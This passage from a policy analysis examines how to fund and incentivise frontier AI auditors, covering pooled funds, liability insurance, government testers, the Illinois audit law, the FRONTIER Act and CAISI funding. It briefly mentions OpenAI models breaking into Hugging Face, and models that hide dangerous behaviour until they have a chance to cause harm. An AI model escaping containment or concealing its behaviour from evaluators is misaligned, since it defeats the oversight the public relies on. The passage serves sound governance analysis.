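Under Koivula and Tlaie's plan, the fund would choose and pay the assessors. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from AI companies and civil society groups. This arrangement should also reduce the antitrust problems that can arise when competitors pool money. Assessors would rotate after a set period so that they didn't come to depend on one company. Anthropic also says that money for evaluators should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

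The fund would start as a voluntary scheme, with the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, bringing the first members together. Voluntary membership would give the companies some power over the fund. If five companies paid equal shares, any one of them could leave after a harsh report and cut the budget by a fifth. A levy set by law would remove that threat.

Central payment was part of a set of reforms that made auditors more truthful in Gujarat, so a fund might well reduce leniency. It does less to offset the cost of careful work. Suppose again that careful work costs an auditor 0.7 more than superficial work, and that companies pay 0.3 more for leniency. If the fund pays every auditor the same fee, it removes the 0.3 premium, but superficial auditors still earn 0.7 more after costs.

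The fund would therefore need to pay on terms that careful auditors are more likely to meet. It could use vigilant payments, which it would take back from an auditor that missed something serious. A levy can replace taxpayers' money, but somebody still has to decide what auditors must do to earn the money.

Koivula and Tlaie would rely mainly on screening assessors in advance. An assessor would need good internal security and a record of finding weaknesses in AI models, and would use methods from an approved list that could change with the technology. Screening would keep out the least serious applicants, but it would make it hard for new auditors to enter the field. The plan reserves none of the money for research, so assessors would still have a reason to wait for somebody else to invent the next test.

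### Insurers that pay for assessments

The German inspection organisation TÜV grew out of a scheme that combined pooling with insurance. Koivula and Tlaie recount that after a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, killing one person, more than 20 entrepreneurs formed an association to inspect and insure boilers. Because the association also provided the insurance, a careless inspection could cost it money.

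Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, proposes a similar combination for frontier AI. The government would require each developer to carry liability insurance from an insurer of its choice, which would assess the developer using its own specialists or an outside evaluation firm. If the developer's AI harmed other people, the insurer would pay for the damage. The insurer would lose money on claims if it set the premium too low and lose the client if it set the premium too high. It could also require the developer to fix any safety problems it found as a condition of continued cover.

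An evaluation firm hired by an insurer would be working for a client that loses money if the assessment is wrong. A developer could still shop around for a lenient insurer, but that insurer would have to pay any claims that resulted from its mistakes.

Weil points to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates cars partly on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians. Car insurers fund it because they pay when drivers injure other people. Fire insurers also backed Underwriters Laboratories, which certifies electrical products, when it began in 1894. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, but Weil thinks this still works because the people who buy a product are usually the ones it could hurt. Much of the danger from frontier AI, however, falls on people who never chose to use it.

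Insurers have no history of AI catastrophes from which to calculate premiums. Weil replies that insurers covered satellites before any had been lost and nuclear reactors before any had melted down. They could base premiums on how much computing power went into a model, how it did in safety tests and how widely the developer had deployed it. They would charge more where the evidence was unclear. This would give developers a reason to support better detection methods, since a convincing test result could lower their premium.

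AI also changes quickly, but commercial insurance policies usually last only a year. Weil suggests that big changes, such as a new frontier training run or a decision to publish a model's weights, should trigger a new assessment before the policy expires.

Individual insurers might be reluctant to pay for new methods, because rivals could use a published test for free. Car insurers avoid this problem by funding their institute together. AI insurers could do the same, although they would have far fewer clients to share the cost. If they covered five developers, a $15 million-a-year research programme would add $3 million to each developer's annual premium, which the largest companies could easily afford.

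The more serious objection is that an insurer can't lose more than it has. Suppose that an insurer covers a developer for up to $10 billion, and that $5 million a year spent on better tests would make a disaster less likely. The tests are worth it to the insurer only if they lower the yearly chance of a full claim by more than

$5 million ÷ $10 billion = 1 in 2,000

Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If an AI disaster cost as much, the same tests would be worth it to society if they lowered the chance by more than

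$5 million ÷ $16 trillion = 1 in 3.2 million

A $5 million test that lowered the chance by one in 100,000 would be well worth the money for society but not for the insurer.

Weil accepts that extreme risks would hardly affect premiums, and suggests several remedies. Insurers would have to disclose their risk assessments and would be liable for false ones. All frontier developers could share the cost of a catastrophe that any one of them caused, much as American nuclear operators do. Courts could award large damages for near misses. The government could share extreme losses with insurers, as the American government does for terrorism. The terrorism scheme caps total insurance payouts at $100 billion a year, about 0.6% of $16 trillion, though Congress could set a different limit for AI.

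Under a government backstop, taxpayers would cover the largest losses. The government, unlike a private insurer, would then have a financial reason to pay for tests of the most extreme risks.

Weil's best reply is that the same precautions often prevent both ordinary and catastrophic losses. Better containment, for example, would have helped when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and it would help in a much worse escape. The argument is convincing for security and monitoring but less so for detecting hidden behaviour, because a model that behaved well until it had the chance to do enormous damage would cause no smaller claims beforehand that might lead an insurer to look for the problem.

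Insurance would probably work best, then, for harms that are fairly likely and that insurers can afford to cover. Koivula and Tlaie also think insurance could help in the long run, with lower premiums for developers that undergo credible outside assessments. They add that this would require strong liability laws, because insurers have nothing to pay for if courts don't hold developers responsible.

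### Testing by the government itself

A government that can't tell careful auditors from careless ones could employ careful people directly. The UK AI Security Institute already does this, and it can spend months on one test or give away its software without recovering the costs from clients.

Bova et al. compare private auditors who receive vigilant payments with a public regulator that has the same detection rate. The regulator deters more unsafe behaviour because it always works carefully, while private auditors sometimes become complacent. In the model, the regulator makes every company in the dilemma zone behave safely.

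It also overregulates much more, because it keeps catching companies and slowing them down where the risks are low, while private auditors mostly stop trying.

Suppose, with the same payoffs as before, that skipping precautions makes a company 1.5 times as fast. At a 60% risk of disaster, inside the dilemma zone, a regulator with a detection rate of 0.6 gets two companies to take precautions and raises their payoffs from 0.3 to 0.5 each. At a 20% risk, below the zone, two unsafe companies would get 0.6 each without a regulator. The regulator doesn't deter them, but it slows them down when it catches them, which lowers their average payoff to about 0.44.

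A real agency might be worse at deterrence than this regulator. Bova et al. assume that the regulator can match private auditors' detection rate and never lowers its standards. Both would be hard for an agency that couldn't match AI companies' salaries or had lost some of its budget.

The comparison also seems to include only the companies' own gains and losses. If a disaster would badly hurt people outside the companies, the regulator's extra deterrence would probably be worth the delays.

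### Lessons from nine other industries

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examined nine systems for auditing other risky industries and favours a larger public role. Eight of the systems were American and covered aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, financial securities, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The ninth was the European Union's system for large online platforms.

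Stein and colleagues, most of them at the University of Oxford, scored each industry on how uncertain its risks were, how badly outsiders could be hurt, how much it cost to verify a company's claims and how sensitive the information was. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where these scores were high, as in aviation and nuclear cybersecurity. They also did more where a few companies dominated the market, partly because there were fewer audits to do. The regulator of radio devices, by contrast, leaves most of the checking to private firms because there are too many devices for it to test them all.

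Stein and colleagues recommend dividing frontier AI auditing between public bodies and private auditors. Public bodies would take part directly in the most sensitive model tests, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings. Private auditors, under public supervision, would handle governance audits, most security audits and standard benchmarks. The government would therefore do most of the work that needs new methods, while private firms would do the more routine work.

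The study describes who audits what, but it doesn't measure which systems work best. Governments may have taken over nuclear and aviation audits for historical or political reasons, and private auditors might have done just as well. The scores are also rough. For example, Stein and colleagues measure how much the public cares about an industry by counting Google News results.

Bova et al. favour private auditors when nobody knows how risky an AI system is, because private auditors give up if they aren't needed, whereas Stein and colleagues treat uncertainty as a reason for public bodies to do more. Bova et al.'s argument is stronger if the main danger is slowing down useful technology, but their own model gives reasons to prefer the regulator if the main danger is missing a catastrophe that would hurt millions of outsiders.

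Bova et al. describe public regulation and private auditing as "complements rather than substitutes", since vigilant payments work only if the government can discover what auditors missed. A government would therefore need some testers of its own even if private auditors did most of the auditing.

### How many testers would a government need?

Stein and colleagues estimate how many auditing staff a public body would need for AI by scaling staff numbers elsewhere to the industry's revenue. They use $25 billion a year, their figure for generative AI in the United States in 2024.

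| What the public body oversees | Auditing staff | Staff if scaled to a $25 billion industry |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants' cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aircraft safety | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Power grids' cybersecurity | Under 30 | 250–400 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Securities | 30 | Under 30 |
| Radio devices | Under 30 | Under 30 |
| Company accounts | Under 30 | Under 30 |

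Stein and colleagues conclude that a large jurisdiction such as the United States would need hundreds of people if AI's risks remain high and a few companies continue to dominate the industry. This estimate is very rough. Scaling by industry revenue turns 40 nuclear specialists into at least 1,250 AI auditors, and revenue may be a poor guide to how many audits an industry needs. They also give a more direct estimate of the workload: collecting evidence on a single threat could take up to a dozen auditors, so 20 separate threats would need up to 240.

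Employing 240 people would cost $120 million a year at $500,000 per person, the figure used for the illustrative auditor. Civil servants usually earn less, but the lower pay makes them harder to recruit. Stein and colleagues give $122,000 as the salary of a nuclear cybersecurity analyst, less than half of the lowest salary METR advertised for researchers in 2026.

The government could avoid some of the hiring problem by appointing and paying private auditors for each job instead of employing them permanently. Stein and colleagues suggest keeping a pool of approved firms and matching them to audits by expertise, with money from both public budgets and industry fees. This would stop developers from choosing lenient auditors, but it would still involve public payment, and the government would again have to judge which auditors were careful.

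Public testing might also be temporary. Stein and colleagues report that public bodies in healthcare and aviation used their access to learn how to check products, wrote more standard guidelines and gradually passed some of the work to private auditors. A government could similarly pay to develop a test for deception and hand it to private auditors once it became routine. This would work better for methods that last for years than for those that new models make obsolete in a few months.

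### What the Illinois law requires

Recent laws do more to increase demand for audits than to fund better ones. Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From 2028, a developer that doesn't get its yearly audit can face a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a repeat violation.

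Under Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer chooses the auditor and can pay it. The payment can't depend on what the auditor finds, and neither can have a financial interest in the other. The developer could still hire a different auditor the following year, as OpenAI could under its own payment policy.

The auditor must have experience employing or hiring people with technical expertise in frontier AI safety. It has a right to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, although the developer can require it to read them on site and restrict note-taking. The report must describe the auditor's methods, any conflicts of interest and how well the developer's internal controls work. The developer must publish a redacted version within 30 days of receiving the report.

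This is a governance audit, which an auditor can do well without testing a model, so the law doesn't create much demand for new detection methods.

Auditors will also have few customers. If ten developers qualified and one auditor won all their business, it would have to charge each developer $1.5 million on top of the cost of the audit to pay for a $15 million research programme. A rival that did no research could charge far less and still meet the law's requirements.

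The law contains something like a levy, because each large developer must pay a proportional share of what it costs the state to administer the law. The money isn't for auditors or research, but Illinois could fund both the same way if legislators agreed.

### The FRONTIER Act and licensed verifiers

The FRONTIER Act would go further. Its sponsors introduced it on July 23, 2026, and the House referred it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce, among others (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Large developers would need a yearly compliance audit, much like the one in Illinois. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body that the government licenses to check AI developers against set standards.

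The verifier would continually assess whether the developer was doing enough to reduce catastrophic risks. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the verifier could see unredacted records at any time. If it decided a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model.

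Unlike the Illinois law, the bill would give verifiers a direct reason to keep their methods up to date. To get a licence, a verifier would have to explain how its tests would keep pace with changes in AI. It would lose the licence if new technology made its methods obsolete, or if models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough. This resembles a vigilant payment, except that the verifier would lose its future business instead of a government payment.

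The threat of losing a licence is stronger when the licence is more valuable. Suppose that a verifier could save $15 million a year by doing no research, and that the government had an even chance each year of finding out. Skipping the research would be profitable unless the verifier expected the licence to bring in more than $30 million in future profits. If there were only a few licensed verifiers, each might earn that much, because developers would have to use one of them. Competition on price would make a licence less valuable and weaken the threat.

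The bill could also deter careful verifiers. If a model it had approved later proved unsafe, a verifier could keep its licence only by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, which the developer had failed to make. A verifier that missed the problem despite using the best available test would have no defence.

Developers would choose their own verifiers, and Weil expects them to look for lenient ones. A government could revoke the licences of verifiers that were too lenient, but Weil points out that this would require technical expertise, and governments' lack of that expertise was a large part of the case for using private verifiers. The bill partly addresses this concern by providing for expert panels to advise on licences, and by requiring Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, to report every year on whether verifiers are independent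 of the AI industry.

Some states have considered similar schemes. Weil describes a pilot in Connecticut in which the state can approve up to five verification organisations. Their certificates would help a company in court without fully protecting it from liability. A California bill, SB 813, would have shielded certified developers from lawsuits, but it failed. Weil argues that such a shield encourages developers to do whatever earns the certificate and gives them little reason to reduce other risks. It would also make a lenient verifier more valuable to developers, which could widen the profit gap.

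The FRONTIER Act, if passed, would stop states from imposing their own audit requirements for catastrophic risk. Its official summary lists the Illinois law as one of its targets, so the Illinois audits might never begin.

### Where the money for new methods would come from

Governments have set aside some money for methods separately from these laws, through the UK's £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund and the European AI Office's contract with METR. Free access to models under the EU's code of practice saves evaluators money on computing but doesn't pay their staff.

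The United States has considered a larger sum for a public body. On June 4, 2026, a bipartisan group in the House released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would formally establish the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. According to news reports, the draft includes $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that the draft would "appropriate" the money, but FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* and MeriTalk, a government technology news site, describe it as an authorization.

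An authorization only permits spending. Congress would still have to appropriate the money in another law, and could provide less than $100 million or nothing. An authorization is more likely, since American bills that set up programmes usually leave funding to separate spending laws.

If CAISI did get the full $100 million, it could employ 200 people at $500,000 each, towards the lower end of what Stein and colleagues' comparisons suggest. It could instead fund six research programmes at $15 million a year each, with $10 million left over. But CAISI would also have to write voluntary standards and guidelines, so only part of its budget would go on testing or new methods.

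The FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft, but its official summary lists no section that funds CAISI, auditors or research. Verifiers would have to keep their methods up to date at their own expense, mostly using fees from the developers they check.
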